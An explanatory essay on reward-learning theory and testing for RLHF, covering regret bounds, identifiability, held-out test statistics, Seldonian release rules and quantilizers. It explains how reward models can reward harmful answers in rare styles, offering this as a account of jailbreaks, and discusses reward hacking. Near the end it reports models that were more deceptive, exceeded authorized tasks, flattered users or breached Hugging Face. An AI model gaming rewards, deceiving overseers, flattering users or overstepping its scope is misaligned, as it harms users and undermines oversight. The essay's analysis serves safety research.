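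$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\mathrm{range}\,R}\right]\le\epsilon$$

leads only to policies whose regret is below $L$. Here $s$ is a prompt, $a$ is an answer, and range $R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest true reward, so $\epsilon=0.01$ allows an average error of 1% of that gap. The policy has to be optimal for $\hat R$, with or without a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Fluri and colleagues rescale regret to run from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

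The definition covers *every* reward model within the tolerance, so a single bad one makes $D$ unsafe, even if no training run would ever produce it. Fluri and colleagues accept this because they treat training as a black box, which lets their results apply to any algorithm.

They begin with good news. If $D$ gives every prompt–answer pair some probability, it is safe for a small enough $\epsilon$. Proposition 3.2 gives a sufficient value for training without a penalty:

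$$\epsilon \;<\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{range}\,J_R}{\mathrm{range}\,R}\cdot\min_{(s,a)}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

Here $J_R$ is the total true reward a policy earns, and $\gamma$ is now a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The product of $1-\gamma$ and the ratio (range $J_R$)/(range $R$) is at most 1, so $\epsilon$ has to be below about $0.71\,L$ times the probability of the rarest pair. If $L=0.1$ and the rarest pair occurs once in a million draws, $\epsilon$ has to be below about 0.00000007.

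The tolerance must be this small because errors on rare pairs barely change the average. If the reward model is wrong by a tenth of the range on a pair with a probability of one in a million, its average error rises by only 0.0000001. For text, the required tolerance is absurdly small, because there are $10^{400}$ sequences of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and the rarest has a probability of at most $10^{-400}$. A better proof would not loosen the requirement much, because Fluri and colleagues show that the formula is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$.

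In practice, then, the developer has to fix $\epsilon$ first and ask which distributions are safe. Proposition 3.3 gives a simple way for a distribution $D$ to be unsafe. Suppose some policy has regret at least $L$, and all its outputs together have probability below $\epsilon$ under $D$. Take a reward model that gives each of these outputs the highest possible reward and is perfect everywhere else. Its average error under $D$ is below $\epsilon$, but the high-regret policy is optimal for it.

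Corollary 3.4 extends this to every distribution. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and there are a hundred policies, each with a regret of at least $L$, whose outputs never overlap. The probabilities of their outputs under $D$ add up to at most 1, so at least one policy's outputs have a probability of 0.01 or less. A reward model can be completely wrong about those outputs and still have an error within $\epsilon$. Collecting different data only changes which policy's outputs have the small probability. The developer can rule out this failure only by reducing the error itself, to below 0.01 for a hundred such policies and below 0.0001 for ten thousand.

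Fluri and colleagues argue that a chatbot could easily satisfy these conditions, because it can give harmful answers in many styles, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space. Annotators will have seen few harmful answers in most of these styles, so a reward model that has learned to penalize bomb-making instructions in English could reward them in a rare style while barely increasing its training error. They suggest this may explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its developers trained it to refuse.

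Besides a list of styles, the corollary requires the developer to account for rare failures, because its regret is an average over all prompts. If dangerous requests make up 1% of prompts, and rewards vary about as much on every prompt, a policy that fails only on those requests has a regret of at most about 0.01, which would count as acceptable with $L=0.1$. The developer would have to choose a much smaller $L$ or give dangerous failures a much larger weight in the true reward.

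For training without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues also show that a distribution $D$ is safe if and only if it satisfies a set of linear inequalities, $M\cdot D>\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{range}\,R$. The matrix $M$ depends on the true reward, so they can compute it only for toy problems. Even when $M$ is unknown, the linearity of the inequalities implies that a mixture of two safe distributions is also safe, but a mixture of a safe distribution and an unsafe one may not be.

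### Why the usual penalty does not rule this out

RLHF departs from this setting by learning from comparisons and by adding a KL penalty. In Theorem 6.1, Fluri and colleagues show that neither change removes the problem. The comparisons are between answers from the reference policy, which gives every answer some probability, and the tolerance applies to the reward model's predicted choice probabilities. If every prompt has at least one answer that is both bad and sufficiently improbable, the distribution is unsafe for RLHF, whichever prompts the developer uses. An answer counts as bad if its reward is below

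$$(1-L)\max_a R(s,a)+L\min_a R(s,a)$$

so if rewards run from 0 to 10 and $L$ is 0.2, any answer worth less than 8 is bad. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet the condition, since they concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

A short calculation shows why the penalty is not enough. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{\hat R(s,a)/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the reference policy gives a bad answer a probability of one in a million, and every other answer scores 0. If the reward model gives the bad answer a score of 1.84, that answer makes up about 99% of the policy's output. A gap of that size is not unusual, since it corresponds to an 86% preference. If the bad answer's probability is instead one in a trillion, a score of 3.22 has the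 same effect. Making the answer a million times rarer therefore less than doubles the error needed, but it reduces the weight of that error in the average by a factor of a million.

### What unlimited judgments leave open

All of these failures involve a reward model with some remaining error. Theorems on identifiability assume unlimited data, so most of the complaints about constants and sample sizes don't apply to them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat a feedback source as a function that takes a true reward and returns the data it would generate. They call the true reward partially identifiable when several rewards would generate the same data. This ambiguity matters only if those rewards disagree on something the developer needs to know.

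Ordinary comparisons are enough to determine how all policies rank if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the comparisons cover everything a policy could do. This holds even though infinitely many reward functions fit the data.

Random errors by annotators even help here. If everyone always prefers A to B and B to C, their choices don't show whether B is better than a coin flip between A and C. An agent may need to know this when deciding whether to attempt a risky fix. If people instead choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, the gaps in log-odds are about 1 and 3. B is well above the midpoint between A and C, so the agent should take B over the coin flip.

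The reassurance does not apply when annotators cannot see something that matters, such as whether a coding agent ran the tests it claims to have run. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a clear report and 3 for having run the tests. Annotators who read only the reports choose clear ones over unclear ones 73% of the time, but their choices are consistent with any reward for running the tests, even a negative one.

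A second group of annotators might see only the execution logs. If they choose tested code over untested code 95% of the time, that implies a gap of 3, but they can't judge the report's clarity. If the values of testing and clarity simply add up, the developer can combine the two sources and work out that tested code with an unclear report beats untested code with a clear one, a comparison neither group made. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, two sources together are strictly less ambiguous than either alone if each settles something the other leaves open. Watching someone in several environments likewise reduces the ambiguity about their reward, according to a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that Skalse and Abate cite.

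Combining sources in this way requires some care with units, because a Bradley–Terry gap measures reward relative to the size of the annotators' random errors. If the log readers' errors were half the size of the report readers', a gap of 1.5 on the report readers' scale would be 3 on the log readers' scale. The developer could correct for this by having both groups also judge some pairs with both the report and the log in view.

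The developer who is considering EEG can therefore know, without recording anyone, that brain signals cannot fill this gap. Two identical reports produce the same brain response on average, whatever the agent did before writing them, so no decoder, however accurate, could find a difference. Brain signals might still be a cheap source of additional judgments.

### Preferences and mistakes

A second source helps less when the uncertainty is about the people themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone does not separate what people want from how they go wrong. Explaining what someone does requires both a reward and a planner, which is a rule for how that person turns the reward into actions. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy lottery tickets and choose sensibly, or he may want money and misjudge the odds. He may even hate buying tickets and always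 do the opposite of what he wants. All three explanations predict another ticket next week, so more observations will never decide between them.

As Skalse and Abate recount, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that favoring simple explanations does not rule out degenerate solutions, even when simplicity is judged for the reward and planner together. The last explanation does seem contrived, but "He wants exactly what he does" is very simple, and it makes mistakes impossible by definition.

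The same problem affects comparisons. If annotators keep choosing flattering answers, they may value flattery, or flattery may bias their judgment. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people's errors are random and equally likely to favor either answer, so it counts any consistent tendency as a preference. The developer could ask people a week later whether the advice had helped them, but this resolves the ambiguity only if the developer assumes that later judgments are closer to what people really want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observations alone can't supply assumptions of this kind.

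Feedback that consists of choices over time has an additional weakness. Many people discount the future hyperbolically, which can lead them to prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Skalse and Abate show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of such people is generally not enough to identify the right policy. A developer who wanted to replace human comparisons with product usage logs would have to account for this.

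### When a negative result justifies a veto

Non-identifiability is the best reason not to use a source of feedback by itself. If two possible true rewards produce identical judgments but require different policies, any method trained only on those judgments does badly under at least one of them. A network might happen to learn the right reward because of its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. But the developer couldn't tell from the feedback that this had happened.

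Such a veto requires the ambiguity to be exact, as it is with two identical reports, but most hidden flaws leave some trace. If annotators pick correct code over subtly broken code 51% of the time, unlimited comparisons would reveal the difference, so the theorem no longer applies. The developer must again ask how many comparisons are enough. It takes about 10,000 just to reduce the margin of error on that 51% to one percentage point, and a slight bias toward neat-looking code could easily outweigh the small preference for correct code.

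Theorem 3.9 gives a reason to distrust one way of using the data when some important weight depends on very few comparisons. It gives no reason to reject the source, because the pessimistic policy succeeds with the same data.

The results of Fluri and colleagues can't be used to rule out a feedback source either, because they would rule out nearly all of them. If real language models meet the condition in Theorem 6.1, as Fluri and colleagues expect, the developer's existing human comparisons are unsafe too, so the results don't help the developer choose between sources. They could still count against deploying any system trained on those sources, which is closer to what Fluri and colleagues conclude. They think that systems which could do real harm need some minimal guarantee, and they call their results "weak evidence" that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes settings.

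The evidence is weak. The reward model in the proof of Corollary 3.4 is right about 99 styles of harmful answer and completely wrong about the hundredth, only because the definition allows it. A network that penalizes bomb-making instructions in English, French and German will probably penalize them in Italian. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that nobody has determined how far these failures explain the errors of real systems. Determining that would require a theory of inductive bias. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists such a theory among its aims.

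Optimization searches for answers the reward model overrates, and so do people who write jailbreaks. A failure that would be very unlikely in a random sample can be the first thing such a search finds.

This makes the theorems most useful for deciding what to check. Suppose a harmful style accounts for one in a million answers. A random test set of 10,000 comparisons, with two answers each, has only about a 2% chance of including it, so a good result on that test is almost no evidence that the reward model handles the style correctly. The developer could instead write 300 harmful answers in that style and check whether the reward model scores a refusal higher each time. If it does so in all 300 cases, its failure rate on such answers is below 1% with 95% confidence. This check only works for styles that somebody has thought of.

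Engineers already knew some of this. Researchers had observed overoptimization, and OpenAI was already penalizing InstructGPT's policy for moving away from its starting point, before Zhu and colleagues proved Theorem 3.9 and supplied "a theoretical rationale" for the penalty. But few engineers would have guessed that inconsistent annotators can be more informative than perfectly consistent ones, or that the data can cover an answer nobody compared.

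## The case for deciding by tests

A developer can test a new feedback source instead of predicting its effect, by training two policies that differ only in whether they used it and having people compare their answers. The developer doesn't need to know whether the true reward is linear or whether the data cover the right directions, because any damage a false assumption does to the policy should show in its answers.

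In the EEG example, one policy would learn from the million human comparisons, and the other from the same comparisons plus the decoded judgments. The judges in the test would state their preferences rather than have them decoded, because a flaw in the decoder could otherwise distort both the policy and its test.

### What a held-out test guarantees

A held-out test, which uses cases that played no part in training, has a formal guarantee of its own. Suppose the developer fixes a policy, draws $n$ prompts independently from those that users will send, and gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Let $\bar s$ be the average score in the test and $\mu$ the average the policy would get in use. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then gives

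$$P\big(|\bar s-\mu|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2nt^2}$$

The inequality holds for any policy, however the developer trained it, so it does not assume realizability or the Bradley–Terry model. It also contains no feature count, coverage coefficient or reward range. It does require that the policy stay fixed and that test cases come from the same distribution as cases in deployment. It does not establish that the score measures what the developer cares about.

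To compare two policies, the developer needs enough judgments to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose people would choose the new policy's answer 52% of the time. By the usual convention, the developer accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one (the power of the test). The number of independent judgments needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\cdot 0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.52\cdot 0.48}}{0.52-0.50}\right)^2\approx 4{,}900$$

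where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With 4,900 judgments, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in the measured win rate) is about 0.7 points. A result above 51.4% is then significant, and a policy with a true win rate of 52% gets one about 80% of the time.

Detecting a win rate of 55% would take about 780 judgments, but detecting one of 51% would take about 19,600. Machine translation researchers ran into this problem earlier. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) cites a power analysis by Wei and Jia, who found that confirming small differences between translation systems would take an infeasibly large budget.

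Still, 4,900 judgments are few compared with what the theorems require. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 52% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.08. The linear theorem of Zhu and colleagues needed about 11 million comparisons to guarantee a regret of 0.1, even with favorable values for everything else. The test needs fewer judgments because it estimates a single number for two policies that already exist. It doesn't show how much better a third policy might be, but a developer choosing between the two doesn't need to know that.

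Safety tests often check for failures that should almost never happen. If a policy failed on 0.1% of cases, the chance of 3,000 independent trials without a failure would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. A clean result in 3,000 trials therefore puts the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the policy fails once, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

An upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate may not be good enough for a widely used system, since a rate that high would mean 1,000 failures in a million conversations. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every failure. If an AI judge misses a fifth of them, 3,000 trials without a flagged failure only put the true rate below about 0.125%, rather than 0.1%. This correction requires an estimate of the share of failures the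 judge misses. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating an imperfect judge for this purpose.

A developer may also have several candidates, perhaps trained with different amounts of the new feedback. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them gets a lucky score. The standard correction divides the permitted chance of error among them. With $k$ candidates, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

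$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

that holds for all of them at once with probability $1-\delta$. For ten candidates, 10,000 cases and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is about 1.7 points. For a single candidate it would be 1.4 points, and for a thousand it would be 2.3, so trying many candidates costs little.

This is enough to bound regret. If every measured score is within 1.7 points of the true one, the candidate with the highest score can be at most about 3.5 points worse than the best of the ten. That bound is not vacuous, although the best of the ten may be far from the best possible policy. It covers only candidates the developer fixed before seeing the test results. A developer who keeps adjusting the policy and rerunning the same test is training on the test data, and the correction for ten candidates no longer applies.

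### How error bars go wrong

The calculations above assume that judgments are independent, but in real tests they often aren't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but grouping them by passage gave 1.34. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, the test would need about nine times as many questions to reach a standard error of 0.44.

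The same applies to a developer who collects 4,900 judgments by showing 490 prompts to ten people each. The ten people who judge a prompt all respond to its peculiarities, and the prompt may happen to suit one of the policies. If judgments about the same prompt have a correlation of only 0.1, the 4,900 judgments provide about as much information as 2,600 independent ones.

Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. To reach the reported precision, those evaluations would need roughly three to six times as much data. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such analyses, reexamines one public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant after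 correcting for the number of comparisons.

Careful test design, such as scoring two models on the same data, can recover much of the lost precision. Suppose a developer fits one reward model with the new feedback and one without, and checks both on the same 10,000 human comparisons. The first is right 73% of the time and the second 72%. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the one-point difference has a standard error of 0.6 points and could easily be chance. But suppose the models are both right or both wrong on 9,000 of the comparisons, and the first gets 550 of the remaining 1,000 right while the second gets 450. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.3 points, and chance alone would rarely produce a split that uneven.

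Miller recommends this kind of paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. If their scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller puts the saving in a worked example at a third, but the formula he gives implies a half.)

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, which also adds noise to its score. Miller calculates that if questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging four answers to each question halves the variance of the score. In this case, extra answers can remove at most two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from which questions the test includes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the randomness of the answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that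 solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 points. Combining pairing with averaging reduces the standard error of a comparison to 1 or 2 points.

### Releasing a policy only if it passes

A test can be part of the training procedure itself. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call such procedures Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a function $g$ that is above zero when a solution behaves unacceptably, and a tolerated chance of error $\delta$. A Seldonian algorithm $a$, given data $D$, must satisfy

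$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

The algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses one to choose a candidate that performs well and looks likely to pass the test, and the other to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's unacceptable behaviour. If the limit is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user can keep the existing system.

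The algorithm declines to return a solution more often when it has less data or a stricter test. In one simulation, Thomas and colleagues predicted job applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. They required the average errors for two groups to differ by no more than 0.1 on a scale from −3 to 3. A strict version based on Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not. A version based on Student's t-test, which assumes that averages follow a normal distribution, needed about 10,000. Over 200 trials, the strict version never returned a solution that broke the rule, and the t-test version did so less often than the permitted 5%.

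Thomas and colleagues also used the t-test version to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Ordinary linear regression overestimated men's grades relative to women's by 0.28 grade points. The Seldonian version kept the gap to 0.03, within a limit of 0.05, with slightly less accurate predictions overall. It returned a solution in all 43,303 runs, but each run left out just one student, so the runs were nearly the same test repeated.

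In a third experiment, on simulated insulin dosing, the algorithm received a short list of candidates instead of searching for one. It tested each of the $l$ candidates with a permitted error of about $\delta/l$, the same correction as for the ten policies above. Without such a correction, a developer who tested ten unacceptable candidates at the 5% level, each on fresh data, would have up to a 40% chance of passing at least one.

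The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure releases an unacceptable system, not the share of released systems that are unacceptable. Suppose a feedback source is so poor that all of 100 training runs produce unacceptable policies. A test with $\delta=0.05$ would stop about 95 of them, but every policy that passed would be unacceptable. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence when there was already good reason to distrust the source, which is one way a theorem about identifiability could still matter to someone who decides by tests.

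Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They fit a reward model to judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model to judgments of harm. Training maximizes helpfulness while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a limit. The developer then runs the finished policy on held-out prompts and releases it only if an upper confidence limit on its average cost is low enough.

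In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a permitted error of 10%, every candidate passed and none was unsafe on a larger test set. If the trials were independent, this result puts the true error rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is just enough to support the 10% limit. Independence is doubtful, however, because Chittepu and colleagues created the training sets by resampling. The trials also can't show how the method handles unsafe candidates, because they didn't include any.

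A larger problem is how Chittepu and colleagues measure harm. Their safety test uses scores from the same cost model they train the policy against, which they fit using the Bradley–Terry model. If the cost model overlooks some kind of harm, the policy can produce it and still pass. The statistical guarantee doesn't depend on Bradley–Terry, but it covers only the average of scores from a model that does. The developer could avoid this by having people judge harm directly in the final test, at greater expense. Limiting the average cost is also a weak requirement, because many very harmless answers can offset a few terrible ones. Chittepu and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee lapses if users' prompts change after release.

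### Testing the feedback, the reward model and the policy

A developer can start testing before the policy is finished. The easiest check is to test the feedback itself, by collecting ordinary human judgments for some of the pairs that the new source has judged and measuring how often the two agree. If decoded brain signals match stated preferences on 60% of 2,000 independent pairs, the margin of error is about two points. But if the pairs come from only 21 people, the result may not carry over to new people, and more recordings of the same 21 would not help much.

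The developer also can't tell random errors from a consistent bias, such as one toward flattery, using the agreement rate alone, and has to look at which pairs the sources disagree on.

The next check is to fit reward models with and without the new feedback and compare their accuracy on held-out human comparisons, as in the 73% and 72% example. This takes much less compute than training two policies, but a more accurate reward model does not reliably produce a better policy.

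Only a test of the policies addresses the developer's actual choice, but its guarantee covers just the two policies tested, and the developer may also want to know whether the feedback source made one better. Training involves randomness, such as the order in which the network sees its data, so two runs on identical feedback produce somewhat different policies. Suppose this randomness alone varies a policy's win rate against a fixed opponent by about one percentage point. The difference between two single runs then typically varies by about 1.4 points, so a two-point advantage for the run with brain signals would be weak evidence that the signals helped. More judgments would give a more precise estimate of the advantage but wouldn't show whether the signals caused it. With four runs of each kind, the typical variation in the difference between their average win rates would fall to 0.7 points.

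This matters a lot to someone about to spend millions of dollars on the new source for every future model, but less to someone only choosing which of two finished policies to release.

### How developers decide now

The leading laboratories explain their releases mostly through tests. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers tests of capabilities and safeguards, evaluations of honesty and user wellbeing, and an assessment of alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judges risk partly by comparison with Fable 5, an earlier and more capable model that it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

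Developers are also trying to make test cases resemble real use, as the guarantee for held-out testing requires. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method in which OpenAI replays past conversations with a candidate model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI ran such a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Replayed conversations don't fully match real use, because users wrote the later messages in response to an older model.

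Published results can also be wrong for mundane reasons. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the original test.

Tests sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what work it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that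 the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the *Journal* did not name. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* notes that the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks.

This resembles a Seldonian decision because better performance could not make up for failing a safety requirement, and the developer kept the existing system. But the press accounts give no threshold, sample size or permitted chance of error, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence was.

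More test cases would probably not have stopped OpenAI from releasing the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. None of its release evaluations measured flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its trials with users rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal it had just added to training. A policy trained to collect thumbs-ups will tend to do well on such a measure even if its answers have become worse. OpenAI had also tested several of the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial until it combined them. It has since promised to block releases on the basis of experts' impressions, even when the metrics look good.

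Reward-learning theory seems to play little or no part in these decisions. There are no reward-learning bounds in OpenAI's full account of the GPT-4o update, or in the excerpts checked from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The rest of a card could contain one, and developers may use theory internally without publishing it.

Deciding by tests also means building the system first, which can itself be dangerous. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations. After OpenAI's models breached the developer platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. A developer who worries that a feedback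 source could produce a dangerous system has no policy to test before training, and so needs other grounds for deciding whether to train it.

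## The case for guarantees that limit optimization

A developer who has no trained policy to test can still test the reference policy. If training or selection can multiply the probability of each output by at most a fixed factor, the new policy's failure rate can be at most that factor times the reference policy's. People who favor this approach assume that the reward model is wrong somewhere and try to limit the harm its mistakes can cause.

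### Capping how much likelier an output can become

Let $c(x,y)\ge 0$ be the harm done by answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and suppose that $\pi(y|x)\le k\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ for every prompt and answer. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,c(x,y)\;\le\; k\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,c(x,y)=k\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c]$$

so expected harm rises at most $k$-fold. The reward model does not appear in the argument, and neither does the Bradley–Terry model. The harm could be of a kind nobody has thought of, provided it is never negative.

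Jessica Taylor built a decision rule on this inequality while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Her "quantilizer" ranks actions by the score the designers have specified, then picks at random from the top share $q$ of what a trusted source would do. The source might be a person or, here, the reference policy. If $q=0.1$, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was under the source, and every other action becomes impossible. In general, $k=1/q$. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much expected harm as relying on the trusted source, and choosing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among rules that limit expected harm in this way.

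Best-of-$n$ selection is a simpler method with a similar guarantee. The developer samples $n$ answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. An answer can't be returned unless it is among the $n$ samples, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its original probability, so $k$ is at most $n$. If the reference policy gives a harmful answer once in a million samples, best-of-16 does so at most 16 times in a million. This would hold however bad the reward model was, even if it were trained on brain signals from a worthless decoder. By contrast, with the KL penalty in the earlier calculation, an overrated answer went from one in a million to 99% of the policy's output.

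The limit on harm also limits how high the policy can score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers scores, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A quantilizer with the same limit on harm, which picks from the top sixteenth of answers, averages 1.97. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 raises the best answer's expected score only to 3.24, but multiplies the limit on harm by more than 60.

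### From limited harm to guaranteed improvement

The inequality doesn't show whether optimization makes the policy better. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. They observe that people choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speeds correlate with shorter commutes as long as the self-driving cars behave like human drivers. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic moved freely, but the cars stuck on the ramps never finished their commutes.

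A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ over the states and actions the reference policy visits. For a chatbot, a state is a prompt and an action is an answer. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy. An $r$-correlated proxy can still be completely wrong about things the reference policy never does.

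Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the proxy, $J$ for a policy's average reward, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues is then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})}\right)$$

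Here $\mu_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the coverage coefficient from the first section minus 1. That coefficient is the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the reference policy's, averaged over the state-action pairs the new policy visits. The theorem applies only if the reference policy also visits all of those pairs.

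Take a single prompt, and suppose the developer picks at random from the half of the reference policy's answers that score above the median. Every answer in that half becomes twice as likely, so $\chi^2$ is 1. With normally distributed scores, the average score rises by 0.8 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.9, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{0.9}\left(0.8-\sqrt{0.19}\right)\approx 0.40$$

so the true reward rises by at least 0.40 of its own standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.5, the bound is $2(0.8-\sqrt{0.75})\approx-0.13$, and the policy could be slightly worse than the reference policy. The guarantee starts at a correlation of 0.6.

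Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the exact worst case. They treat training as a contest in which an adversary picks the true reward that is worst for the policy, out of all those with the required correlation, and the developer picks the policy that does best against this adversary. If $g$ is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the guaranteed improvement is

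$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

again in standard deviations of the true reward. In the example this gives 0.46 at a correlation of 0.9 and −0.12 at 0.5. Both formulas are positive exactly when $g^2$ exceeds $(1-r^2)\chi^2$, so the newer one changes how much improvement a developer can count on, but never whether there is any.

The worst case can be contrived. At a correlation of 0.5, the least favorable true reward rises with the score everywhere except at the median, where it drops by almost three standard deviations. This reward gives a bad result only because the developer put the cutoff exactly there. If the true reward and the score were jointly normal, the same selection would improve the true reward by 0.40 standard deviations.

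A developer can also get a guarantee at a correlation of 0.5 by selecting more gently. Suppose the new policy multiplies each answer's probability by $1+az$, where $z$ is the answer's score in standard deviations from the average. The true reward then rises by exactly $ra$ standard deviations, because the correlation $r$ is the average of $z$ times the true reward, also measured in standard deviations from its average. Probabilities can't be negative, so if the lowest scores are three standard deviations below the average, $a$ can be at most 1/3. At that limit, every true reward with a correlation of 0.5 rises by 0.17 standard deviations. The earlier formula guarantees only 0.09 for the same policy.

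This calculation has to use the correlation between the modeled reward and the true reward across answers to the same prompt. The two may correlate well over a whole dataset only because both are higher on easy prompts, which doesn't help in choosing between answers.

### Where the correlation comes from

The developer can estimate the correlation before training, which isn't possible for regret. The estimate requires a sample of the reference policy's answers, careful ratings of them, and the reward model's scores. Noise in the ratings usually makes the estimate too low, which is the safer direction for an error.

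Rare disasters are a more serious problem. Suppose one answer in a million is 100 standard deviations worse than average, and the reward model is perfect except that it fails to penalize that answer. The true correlation is about 0.995, and the theorem's bound correctly allows for a loss of about 0.1 standard deviations when $\chi^2$ is 1. But a sample of 10,000 answers would almost certainly not include that answer, so the developer would measure a perfect correlation. The ratio cap works better here because it doesn't depend on knowing $r$.

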